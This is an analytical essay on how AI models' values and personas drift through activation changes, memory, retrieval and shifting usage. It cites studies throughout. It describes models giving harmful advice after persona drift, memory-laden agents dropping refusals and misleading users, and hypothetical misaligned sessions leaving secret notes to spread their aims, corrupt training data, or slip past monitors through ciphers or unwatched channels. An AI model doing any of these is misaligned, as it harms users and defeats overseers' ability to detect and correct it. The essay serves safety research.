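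Lu and colleagues set τ near the default Assistant's average position and applied the cap at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without the cap, the three models gave harmful answers to such prompts 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the harmful question alone. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, although the figure in Anthropic's summary is roughly 50%. Overall performance did not fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The team chose the settings that did best on these same tests, so the cap may do somewhat less well on new ones.

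They also replayed some of the long conversations with the cap on and the user's messages unchanged. Qwen no longer encouraged the user who thought Qwen was conscious. In another conversation, a lonely user told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind, and the uncapped model endorsed the idea. With the cap, Llama treated the message as a sign of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

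The stored weights were the same with and without the cap, so a difference in temporary states was enough to produce or prevent the harmful advice. The cap is part of the software, so it does change the rule p, as a defender of the fixed-weights view can point out. But it does nothing when the model is already near the Assistant end. It blocks movement away from that end during the conversation, and the character view attributes the harm to that movement.

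### Is a position on the axis a value?

A persona's position on the axis can reveal little about its values, including its honesty, as the angel and the demon show. The axis shows that a model has left the Assistant persona, but not which persona it has adopted instead. Lu and colleagues leave it to future work to connect profiles of preferences and values to a model's internal states.

Defenders of the character view can answer that the axis only has to detect a change of character, because a character includes values. The results with insecure code suggest that traits do occur together, and the results with capping suggest that the change affects conduct as well as tone. Researchers would still have to check which values changed in each case, because a model that slips into mystical prose but still refuses to help with ransomware may have changed only its style.

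The Assistant may also remain partly present when a model plays another role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) split the activations of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, into features, which are directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared the model's ordinary answers with its answers in four assigned roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with stories it wrote about other characters. At the three layers they studied, from early to late, ordinary answers shared 30, 44 and 24 features with role play, but only 1, 7 and 4 with stories. When they amplified certain features, the model returned to the Assistant even after it had begun answering in a role. They conclude that a role keeps a core of the Assistant and adds to it, whereas a character in a story has no such core.

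These findings count against the idea that one character replaces another, and they make it easier to speak of value drift. If a different character replaced the Assistant, nobody's values would have changed, just as a cashier's values don't change when a ruder colleague takes over the register. A shared core provides some continuity, so a single speaker can hold one value early in a conversation and another later. However, some of the Assistant's features govern habits such as repeatedly offering help, and the survival of those features is little evidence about whether its honesty survives too.

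Danilov and colleagues also identified a theatrical state they call Immersive Simulation Mode, which distinguishes role play and stories from ordinary answers. It sometimes appeared when a user expressed strong emotion to the ordinary Assistant. Gemma entered it immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns, so whether the change is gradual may depend on the model.

### Simulated users and older models

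Language models played the users in the drift experiment, and they may not talk as people do. Lu and colleagues had a person read every transcript to check that it seemed natural, and they found the same pattern with three different models as the user. They agree that a study with human users is still needed. The experiment shows that ordinary-looking conversations can make a model drift, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose the users and the topics. Real conversations have gone wrong in similar ways, as Bing's did in 2023, and OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long chats.

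The three models were not the best available either. The researchers needed access to activations, which ruled out commercial models such as GPT-5, and none of the three reasoned before answering. *ContextEcho* partly addresses this objection because it found persona drift across 23 models from ten organisations, though some barely drifted.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, also tested commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They had two copies of the same model debate controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and compared the resulting text. The debates began alike, but each model's later answers became similar to each other and distinct from other models' answers, whatever the topic. This also happened when the researchers removed the assigned sides, and when they repeated some debates with different random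 seeds. Neither study covers the strongest models in use at the end of 2026, which may hold to their default character either more or less firmly.

Lu and colleagues also worked only in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) later reported that the axis differs across languages, so a cap that works in English may need adjusting for other languages.

### Is the disposition to change character fixed?

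Ko and Geiping's result gives some support to the fixed-weights view. If conversations with a given model reliably end in the same region, training seems to have built that tendency into the weights.

janus's comparison with physics supplies a reply. The laws of physics stay the same throughout a person's life and govern everything she does, yet she can become crueller between the ages of thirty and fifty. A fixed law is compatible with change in the things that obey it. The two views can therefore agree that the weights fix how a character will respond to each conversation, and still disagree about whether the law or the character has the values.

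The strength of this reply depends on whether the model has any goals apart from those of its characters. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system with no aims of its own, and the Assistant is a person in a simulation that it runs. All the values then belong to characters, so a change of character can change the values completely. At the other extreme, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons, and a change of character would leave its real values untouched. Marks and colleagues think that strong versions of the alien-agent view fit the evidence poorly, because outside chat conversations the models usually continue the text with no sign of a coherent goal.

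They also describe a case between these extremes. Suppose a model has learned two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. The developer trains the model to be knowledgeable in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to answer as Alice on most subjects and to switch to Bob, who truthfully says he doesn't know, when the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, but the system deceives the user through its rule for choosing between them, so someone who checked only whether the characters were honest would miss the deception.

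One experiment suggests that a model's preferences extend beyond the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was flipping a coin to choose a task. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the model systematically favoured the task that the Assistant prefers. Before post-training, the same model usually gave the two results about equal chances.

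Marks and colleagues offer more than one explanation. The model as a whole may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may leak into every character the model produces. Either way, some preferences might survive a change of character. For example, a model could lose the Assistant's caution by turn 100 of a conversation with a lonely user but still steer away from poisoned water.

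## The view that the whole deployed system drifts through memory and retrieval

A change in a model's character during one conversation normally disappears when the user opens a new chat, but memory can carry it over. Suppose a companion chatbot loses its caution while talking to a lonely user, and the software saves a note that this user prefers agreement. The software then loads that note into the next session before the user types anything. Some researchers therefore look at the whole deployed system, which includes the weights, instructions, stored text and tools. They count a lasting change in the stored text as a lasting change in the agent.

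*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a list of four parts, θ = (M, mem, T, W). M is the language model, mem is the memory, T is the set of tools, and W is the workflow, meaning the steps by which the system calls the model and combines its answers. After each task, an update rule can change any of the four. The paper is about safety, but its notation also expresses the claim about values, since θ can change while M stays the same.

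A woman who can't form new memories might run her life from a notebook that she reads every morning. Predicting what she will do next month requires knowing what is in the notebook as well as what she is like. A defender of the fixed-weights view would call the notebook an input that anyone can take away to get the old behaviour back. That reply works less well for an assistant with memory, because a new session no longer removes the accumulated text. Someone has to find it and delete it, and by then the agent may have copied it into other notes, code and tools.

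### How a new belief can redirect an old goal

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) argues that an agent can keep its goals and still begin to act very differently if its beliefs change, because its beliefs determine what it thinks those goals require. He imagines an agent meant to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. The agent reasons about what counts as a person, concludes that some animals or AI systems do, and stores that conclusion in memory. It then applies the same three values to many more beings, although its weights have not changed.

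Most of what an agent learns does not redirect its goals. Herd gives the example of remembering which folder a certain kind of report belongs in. He thinks developers would find it hard to block the beliefs that do redirect an agent's goals without also blocking the ones that make it good at its job.

Bostrom's distinction between final goals and subgoals suggests the objection that the agent has only learned something. This is probably true of another of Herd's examples, a child who becomes vegetarian after realising that meat comes from killed animals. She may have cared about animals all along, and might eat her dinner if she found out that it came from a laboratory. But no observation would show the agent that it was wrong about who counts as a person. Its conclusion changes whom its goals are about, so it is more plausibly a change of values than the child's discovery is.

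Herd had little evidence that this was already happening. He mentioned reports of chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, that said they were self-aware and wanted to survive, and he thought memory may have contributed. He called these signals noisy and had not examined them closely. As of April 2025, he also knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning in the way that worried him.

### Other people's text and the system's own

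Retrieval supplies text that other people wrote. If a company edits its handbook to allow more refunds, an assistant that retrieves the handbook will grant more refunds, but this isn't drift because the company intended the change. Memory supplies text that the system itself wrote in earlier sessions, so what it did before can affect what it does next.

We can write this as a loop. Let s(t) be the stored text at the start of session t, and let U be the rule by which the software updates it:

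s(t+1) = U(s(t), transcript(t)).

The transcript also depends on s(t), because the model has that text in its context while it answers. A small change in the store can alter the transcript, which alters the store again, even if the weights and the rule U stay fixed. If the system only retrieves from a source it cannot write to, there is no loop. The source may change, but nothing the model writes will change it.

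Memory can use the same mechanism as retrieval. In the comments on Herd's essay, the writer Gwern concluded that ChatGPT's memory worked this way in 2025. Users found that the model recalled a detail from another session either fully or not at all. This suggests that the software was retrieving pieces of text, since retraining the weights for each user would probably have produced vaguer recall.

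Retrieved text can also do harm without changing the agent's values. Shao and colleagues created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the time. When the researchers told the agents to check the projects for safety first, that model's refusal rate rose to 69%. The agents had apparently failed to look for the danger, which is different from not caring about it. But if an agent saves and reuses the tool, other people's code becomes a lasting part of the system.

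Memory and retrieval are harder to distinguish when many agents read and write in the same place, such as a shared code repository or a social network. One session then retrieves text that another session wrote, and this feedback loop runs through the outside world.

### How a rare note could become common

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published in May 2025, describes how such a loop could turn a rare disposition into a common one. Redwood, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, imagines an AI that occasionally notices that it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but once in a while it writes a prominent note encouraging later sessions to improve AI welfare in secret. As more sessions read such notes and add to them, the concern could become strong enough to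 motivate the AI to corrupt the training data of future models.

Redwood Research argues that some values are especially likely to spread in this way. An AI that wants to influence the distant future has a reason to pass that wish on to later sessions, unlike an AI that only wants to finish its current task. The memory may therefore accumulate the values that developers have most reason to fear. Omohundro made a similar argument about agents that protect their goals from changes to their code. AIs can also spread a trait without meaning to, if later sessions imitate what they read.

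A trait tends to spread when each note that expresses it leads to more than one similar note on average. As a made-up example, suppose five later sessions read each note and 30% of them write a similar one. Each note then leads to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 new notes on average, so a single note leads to about 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 new notes in the tenth round. If only 10% of readers write a similar note, each note leads to 0.5 new ones, and even 100 initial notes lead to an average of only about 0.1 in the tenth round. With five readers per note, the trait tends to spread if more than 20% of them write a similar note and die out if fewer do.

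Chance in a few early sessions could also determine whether the same deployment drifts or stays stable. Even if each reader has a 30% chance of copying the note, there is a 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% chance that none of the first five does. If every reader acts independently, the chance q that the whole line of notes eventually dies out is about 32%, the smallest positive solution of q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁵.

The 30% depends largely on the model, but the number of sessions that read each note depends on the software. If only two sessions read each note, the same model would produce an average of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 new notes from each one, and the trait would die out. Testing the model alone therefore can't establish whether a trait will spread. This is a good reason to assess the whole system for safety, whether values belong to the model or to the system.

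Tests before release can also miss the note that starts the process. If such a note appears in one session in 100,000, a developer who runs 10,000 test sessions has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A service with a million sessions a day would produce about ten such notes daily. Redwood Research adds that a developer could fill a test memory with as much text as the real one will hold, but could not easily reproduce the long history that determines which notes survive.

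In May 2025, Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, which it published in May 2026, presents the risk as more serious. It describes spread during deployment as the most plausible near-term way for an AI to start consistently working against its developer, though still quite unlikely with the models available then. It also describes routes besides memory. A misaligned session might leave traces in shared code, or gain access to the company's servers and tamper with the system prompts and memory files that other sessions receive.

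### Would anyone notice?

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, argues that people would probably notice such a spread. If a coding session came across something that made it misaligned, it would have to push code, send internal messages or ask users to post on its behalf to pass its new objectives to other sessions. Automated monitors or employees read the text in all of these channels. Anthropic expects that if a large piece of such information reached hundreds of sessions in a few days, at least one human operator or researcher would come across it.

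Anthropic also expects early failures to give a warning. The first attempt to spread misalignment might be caught before it gets far, or the misalignment it causes in other sessions might be easy to spot. Anthropic accepts that a model could write in a code that monitors can't read, or find a channel that nobody watches. It considers this risk low because Mythos Preview did not seem to use encoded reasoning in training, and because recent models often struggle to invent complex ciphers that monitors can't decode. Misalignment that spread over the open internet would be monitored less, but Mythos Preview was not widely deployed.

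The example with 1.5 new notes per note partly supports Anthropic's argument, because a trait that spreads widely gives people many opportunities to catch it. The expected total from the first note through the tenth round is about 171 notes. If a monitor has an independent 2% chance of recognising each one as a problem, the chance that it misses all 171 is 0.98¹⁷¹, or about 3%.

But the chances of detection may not be independent. A monitor that classifies one note as harmless will probably classify 170 similar notes the same way. Anthropic's argument is strongest for complex plans and strange prompts, which stand out to a reader, and weaker for a note such as "customers who get refunds leave better ratings", which looks like ordinary business advice. Redwood Research raises a related concern that models might pass on a tendency through text that looks harmless to a reader, although it expects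 any serious misbehaviour that followed to be noticeable in current models.

Redwood Research largely agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview. It objected that much of the argument relied on the model being poor at long, stealthy plans, which Redwood expected to change soon. It also complained that the document's overall risk assessment didn't return to the subject. The reports it checked on Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not discuss this kind of spread.

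Anthropic has used the same heading about constraints on propagation in another risk report, so the argument is not unique to Mythos Preview. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". That estimate covers misalignment from every source, so the increase is weak evidence about spread through memory.

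### Agents that learn from their own records

Shao and colleagues tested whether memory can make an agent less safe when nobody is attacking it. They built a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B and had it work through three rounds of real software problems, summarising strategies from its attempts. They then asked it for harmful code. Without the strategies in its context, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests, and 0.6% succeeded. With the strategies, it refused 54.4%, 20.6% succeeded, and the remaining quarter were neither refused nor successful.

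The strategies came from ordinary programming work, so nobody had taught the agent to help criminals. Perhaps the notes gave more weight to completing the task than to avoiding harm. Or pages of coding advice may have led the agent to treat every request as a coding problem. Researchers could check by giving the agent equally long notes on an unrelated subject.

An agent's safety also depends on how much authority it gives its memories. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat the memories as references and decide independently, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and successful harmful requests fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. The agent was still much less safe than it had been without memory.

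Another of their experiments comes closer to a change in what an agent treats as worth doing. The researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. The seven leading models they tested gave no unsafe answers without the history. With the history in context, models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed what had worked before, against the interests of users or companies, in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 did this least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often.

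In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because its history favoured reassurance. A service agent that offers refunds nobody asked for can reasonably be described as merely mistaken about what its employer wants, if earlier refunds earned good ratings. That description fits the medical agent poorly, because any plausible employer would want it to call for help.

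The researchers wrote those histories by hand, so the experiment tested how agents read memory but not what they choose to write. In a further simulation, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B both wrote and read its own memory while serving customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its safety stayed steady until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Ten questions at a time are too few to establish how common this is, but the simulation shows that one such exchange can be enough to cause a collapse.

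By contrast, when Shao and colleagues had models retrain their own weights, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Memory can change an agent in a single step, even though the word "drift" suggests gradual change. A provider that checks only for slow trends could miss a sudden change like this.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also compares models with and without such memories and explains how the problem arises. Agents save the interactions that earned good feedback, then retrieve them when a new task looks similar. The feedback determines which past behaviour guides the agent, even if customers gave high ratings for the wrong reasons.

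A system can also become less safe without any change to its weights or memory. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for a better workflow for coding tasks. The workflow it found had the model write three answers and then choose among them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, partly because the selection step favoured detailed answers. The model's own values stayed the same, so anyone who holds the whole-system view has to say either that the system has values of its own or that only some changes in a system's behaviour are changes in its values.

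### Companions that are supposed to stay the same

If stored text can make an agent drift, it might also keep one stable. The interviews in *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describe women who keep files about the identity and history of their AI companions and load them into new sessions, sometimes as "handover letters". One method the paper lists is keeping the persona and its records independent of any single model, so that the companion can move to different weights. For a user who does this, the companion's identity depends more on the text than on the weights.

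Stored text does not reliably preserve a character, however. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (2026) introduces ANCHOR, a test covering 2,008 synthetic conversations with 27 personas, nine interaction schedules, three memory settings and four models. It tests for "persona collapse", in which a companion loses its role, boundaries, values or style, and "behavioral drift", in which these weaken gradually or repeatedly. No combination of model and memory setting reliably preserved both the persona and the shared history.

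ANCHOR measures the persona with a 102-item questionnaire and with judgments of individual turns. It measures memory of the shared history with 110 multiple-choice questions, on which the models averaged 44.4%. On questions about the user's state, they did little better than random guessing among four options. Forgetting that a user was grieving is a serious fault in a companion, but it isn't a change of values. The persona results bear more directly on drift. The questionnaire and the turn-by-turn judgments disagreed, which suggests that a companion's description of itself is weak evidence about how it will behave. The results also depended on who or what did the judging.

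*AI YOU Town* (2026) reports better results from a system that periodically refreshes a stored description of the character. In one test, seven agents with assigned personality traits played Werewolf, a game of accusation and deceit, for 100 turns. For three of four models, the agents' traits drifted less with refreshing than when they had the original description and the full dialogue. GPT-4o-mini's drift score fell from 0.036 to 0.008, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose slightly, from 0.013 to 0.015. The loop's update rule U can therefore counteract drift by repeatedly restoring the original description, but it can also cause drift if it saves whatever was popular.

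Memory of the user can also cause drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a finding by Jain and colleagues that adding interaction context can make a model more inclined to agree with the user. Raphael Roche, who commented on Herd's essay, noticed something similar in ChatGPT. As its memory filled up, the model seemed more intelligent and appeared to share Roche's values and interests. Roche welcomed this change, which is partly what personalisation is for. It becomes drift when the assistant starts to withhold corrections that its developer wanted it to make, and a user who is pleased with the assistant may be unlikely to notice.

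### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for a time called itself MechaHitler in posts on the social network X. Redwood Research cites this as a case of character traits spreading through the internet during deployment. But Redwood doesn't trace which posts Grok had read before it used the name, and a change in Grok's instructions could have produced similar posts.

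The two explanations predict different patterns. If the trait spread, Grok's early posts, or users' copies of them, must have entered the context of later replies. Replies with the name in their context would then use it much more often than other replies to similar questions, and the number of such posts would grow from a few initial cases. If new instructions were responsible, Grok's tone would change across unrelated conversations as soon as they took effect, even where it had read none of the earlier posts. Restoring the old instructions would end the episode even if the offensive posts stayed online. Once the name was famous, many users would have asked Grok about it, which complicates both predictions.

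Both explanations could be partly right. In the example with five readers per note, an instruction that raised the share of readers who repeat a trait from 10% to 30% would make a trait spread that would otherwise die out. Someone with Grok's logs could test this by replaying the same conversations under the old and new instructions, with and without the earlier posts. Without that comparison, the episode shows how a public chatbot's words could return to it, but is only weak evidence that those words caused the later posts.

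### Swapping and deleting the memory

Researchers can test how stored text contributes to drift by changing it while the weights stay fixed. They could start two copies of an assistant with the same weights and instructions, let them work for different customers for six months, and then ask both the same questions many times. If the answers differ by more than chance, the researchers could swap the memories and ask again. If the difference moves with the memories, the stored text caused it. They could also delete the memories and see whether both copies return to their original behaviour, though they would have to delete any notes the assistants had left in code, tools or shared documents too.

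Shao and colleagues did something like a deletion test when they compared models with and without a history of past actions. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports a more direct test on long-running agents given a persona in their system prompt. When the persona text was present on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When the researchers removed it after a single automated check-in message, all ten sessions failed in some way, and in eight the agent visibly separated itself from the persona. Repeating the exchange up to 15 times did not make failure more likely, so the failures were not a gradual drift.

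But removing the text didn't always remove the character. After a conversation with a human in which the agent had fully expressed the persona, 20 sessions resumed without the persona text. None showed this separation, because the conversation history had preserved the character. Restoring the text made the agent act like the persona again, but the agent did not always treat the persona as "I". Someone who deletes a harmful memory should therefore check the rest of the context too, and should not rely on the agent's manner alone.

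*MicroVerse* (2026) tracks how agents' written descriptions of themselves change over time, which helps show what they put into memory. To find out whether a changed description affects behaviour, a tester would have to give it to a fresh copy of the model and watch what the copy does. *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* proposes similar tests, which check whether a previously aligned model continues misaligned behaviour that it inherits from another model's context.

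A defender of the fixed-weights view could accept any result of a swap, because on that view memory is only an input. Repeating the whole history would be a better test of the disagreement. Researchers could start 20 copies with empty memories, give them similar customers, and let each build its own store. If nearly all of them came to value ratings over customers' interests, the tendency was already in the weights and the feedback, and a long enough test before release could have found it. If the copies ended up with different priorities, nobody could tell from the weights and instructions alone what a particular copy had come to care about. Herd thinks either outcome is possible.

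## The view that drift is a change in who uses the model and for what

A chatbot with fixed weights, unchanged software and no memory can still give more bad answers this year than last if people ask it different things. The same answers can also become less acceptable if readers change their minds about what is right.

People who call these changes drift see values as a matter of fit between a model and its users. Their view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a model's overall behaviour changes when the mix of users and tasks changes. The second is that a fixed model can stop fitting people whose values, norms or circumstances change.

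Machine-learning engineers similarly distinguish between covariate shift and concept drift. Covariate shift, which the FDA calls data drift, is a change in the inputs. Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input, which can happen when doctors redefine a disease that a program detects in X-rays. An unchanged program may make more mistakes in either case.

### How the mix changes the average

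Sort all conversations into kinds, and let m be the share of each kind and r the rate of some behaviour within it. The overall rate B is the sum of m · r over the kinds. Its change between time 1 and time 2 splits in the same way as the change in average behaviour did for single inputs:

B(2) − B(1) = Σ m₂ · (r₂ − r₁) + Σ (m₂ − m₁) · r₁.

The first sum is the part due to behaviour within each kind of conversation, and the second is the part due to the mix of conversations. Suppose a model affirms users' false beliefs in 2% of practical chats and 12% of personal ones, and personal chats rise from 10% to 30% of the total.

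| Kind of chat | Rate of affirming false beliefs | Share before | Share after | Adds to overall rate before | Adds to overall rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 2% | 90% | 70% | 1.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Personal | 12% | 10% | 30% | 1.2 points | 3.6 points |
| All | – | 100% | 100% | 3% | 5% |

The rates within each kind stay the same, so the first sum is zero. The second is (0.7 − 0.9) · 2% + (0.3 − 0.1) · 12%, or 2 percentage points, which accounts for the whole increase. A person with a personal question faces the same 12% risk as before, but in a service with a million chats a day, the model now affirms false beliefs in 50,000 of them instead of 30,000.

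A shift in the mix of chats can also hide an improvement in the model. If the provider switched to a new snapshot that affirmed false beliefs in only 8% of personal chats, the overall rate after the shift would be 0.7 · 2% + 0.3 · 8% = 3.8%. That is higher than the original 3%, so someone who saw only the overall rates would conclude that the new model was worse.

### How much usage has changed

Who uses ChatGPT and for what has changed a lot. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study in which the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations. Among users whose names were typically masculine or feminine, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Messages unrelated to work rose from about half of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages grew 3.4-fold and non-work messages grew eightfold.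 More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use happened within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, so it came mostly from existing users.

Work-related use of consumer ChatGPT continued to decline steadily through December 2025, according to OpenAI data reported in Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). In its Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because some students were on holiday. The average value of the tasks, measured by what American workers earn for doing them, fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. Anthropic attributes most of this to an increase in simple questions, such as those about sports results, and to coding work moving to its service for developers.

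A change in how people use one product may only mean that some users moved to another. If programmers switch from ChatGPT to Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the share of personal questions in ChatGPT rises even if their number stays the same. OpenAI's public usage data probably understate technical work because they exclude Codex and business accounts.

New features can also change the mix of uses. In *From asking to doing* (2026), OpenAI reports that the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% after it released a new image generator in April 2026. Over the previous year, the share of messages sent by people over 35 also rose in nearly every country, by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. The service's models changed several times, so these figures show that usage shifts, but not how it would shift if the model stayed fixed.

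"Personal" also covers much ordinary use. In the study with Deming, relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages, and most other non-work use was for things people once got from a search engine, a tutor or a cookbook. The rise in non-work use therefore does not measure how many people ask a chatbot the kinds of questions that tend to draw flattery.

### How much behaviour differs between topics

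A change in the mix of conversations matters only if the model behaves differently in different kinds of conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives real rates to compare with the illustrative ones. Researchers examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found that users asked for personal guidance in about 6% of them. An automatic grader classified 9% of these as sycophantic, meaning that Claude agreed or praised too readily. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

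Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for 12% · 25%, or 3 of the 9 percentage points. The other topics must have averaged about 6.8%. If the share of relationship questions doubled to 24% and the rate for each topic stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to 0.24 · 25% + 0.76 · 6.8%, or about 11%. The change across all of Claude's conversations would be small because few of them ask for guidance.

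The way users argue matters as well as the topic. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. A fixed model could therefore become more sycophantic overall if its users pushed back more often.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger contrast between topics. The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 by "disempowerment potential", which is present when a conversation could lead users to believe falsehoods, or when users hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. This potential was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. If a tenth of all traffic moved from software to relationships, the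 overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points.

The values that a model expresses also vary with the topic. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied 308,210 conversations in which Claude's answers required judgment, all from one week of February 2025. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the values behind each answer and found 3,307 distinct values. "Healthy boundaries" appeared disproportionately in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. If more people asked for relationship advice, a tally over all conversations would show Claude expressing "healthy boundaries" more often, even though it would give each person the same advice as before.

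Users' languages are also part of the mix. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* covered 309,815 conversations from May 2026 and found systematic differences in the values Claude expresses, both between models and between languages. The effect seems modest, since the four dimensions the researchers used to summarise Claude's values captured only about 15% of the variation left after they controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Still, a provider that gains many users in a new country should expect its totals to move a little because of language alone.

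### An increase that the mix did not fully explain

Sharma and colleagues come closest to testing the usage-mix claim over time. They classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common, with the clearest increase after May 2025. The topics with the highest rates also gained share, as the usage-mix claim predicts. But the rates within those topics rose too, so the researchers conclude that the changing mix can't explain the whole increase.

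The weights were not fixed over this period, because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the increase. The new models may explain the remainder, but the increase built up over several months instead of jumping on the release date. The people who rate conversations may also have changed. For example, as models improve, fewer users may have a reason to complain about broken code, so personal conversations would make up more of the ratings.

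A rate within a topic can rise even if the model stays the same, because a topic contains different kinds of chats. Suppose that half of the personal chats in the earlier example are everyday questions, where the model affirms false beliefs 4% of the time, and half are from people in a crisis, where it does so 20% of the time. The average is 12%. If crisis chats grow to three quarters of personal chats, the average is 0.25 · 4% + 0.75 · 20% = 16%. A researcher who had only the label "personal" would see the rate rise and might wrongly conclude that the model had changed. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of vulnerability in users, such as acute distress, rose more steeply than any other factor they tracked, which could produce this effect. They couldn't tell whether users were more vulnerable or only more willing to say so.

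Finer categories reduce the problem, but removing it requires identical inputs. Anthropic used them in its study of personal guidance, where it had newer models continue real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Users can't have caused this difference, since both models received the same text. The rates don't describe ordinary traffic, because Anthropic chose conversations that already contained sycophancy.

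The same method could test the usage-mix claim directly. A provider could keep one dated snapshot, save a random sample of conversations every month for two years, and count how often the snapshot behaved badly in each sample. It could then rerun the first month's conversations. If the monthly rate had risen but the rerun gave the original rate, the inputs would explain the increase. Few public studies follow a single snapshot as its users change. Huang and colleagues covered one week, the usage reports mostly track what people ask rather than how well the model answers, and Sharma and colleagues' year of data spans several models.

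### Uses that no test covered

The mix can also come to include inputs that were absent before. While an input's share is zero, it adds nothing to the overall rate, however badly the model would respond to it, so a test based on past usage can't reveal the problem.

Anthropic relied partly on past usage when it assessed the risks of Claude Mythos Preview. It thought the model was unlikely to have harmful tendencies that its tests had failed to bring out, in part because the tests included real data from a trial among its own staff. It added that the "remaining risk in this category comes from distributional shift in internal usage", for example if staff made heavy use of new software around the model that elicited behaviour nobody had seen. The category covers only tendencies that testing missed, and Anthropic named other risks elsewhere in the assessment.

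A defender of the fixed-weights view would say such a tendency was in the weights from the start, but both sides have reason to retest the model when people begin to use it in a new way.

### When people's standards move

So far the standard for a bad answer has stayed fixed. Now let w(x) be the probability that the model's answer to input x conflicts with the standards of the people it serves. The average conflict F is the sum of D(x) · w(x) over all inputs, where D(x) is the share of each input as before. Its change splits in the familiar way:

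F(2) − F(1) = Σ D₂(x) · [w₂(x) − w₁(x)] + Σ [D₂(x) − D₁(x)] · w₁(x).

Fixed weights and fixed software made the first sum zero for behaviour. They don't make it zero here, because w depends on people as well as on the model.

Suppose parents ask a model whether it is acceptable to post photographs of their young children online, and it says yes in 80% of runs. At first, 25% of parents think posting them is wrong. If answers are paired with parents at random, the answer conflicts with the parent's view 0.8 · 0.25 + 0.2 · 0.75 = 35% of the time. Ten years later, 75% of parents think it is wrong. The model still says yes to the same question in 80% of runs, but its answer now conflicts with the parent's view 0.8 · 0.75 + 0.2 · 0.25 = 65% of the time.

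Some of what looks like outdated values is only outdated information. A model trained before an epidemic might encourage people to shake hands, but a sentence about the epidemic in the system prompt could be enough to correct it, since the model already favours protecting people's health. The photographs are different if parents now think a child's consent matters more than they used to. Telling the model about this change would let it describe parents' opinion accurately, but it would still have to give the child's consent more weight in its own advice.

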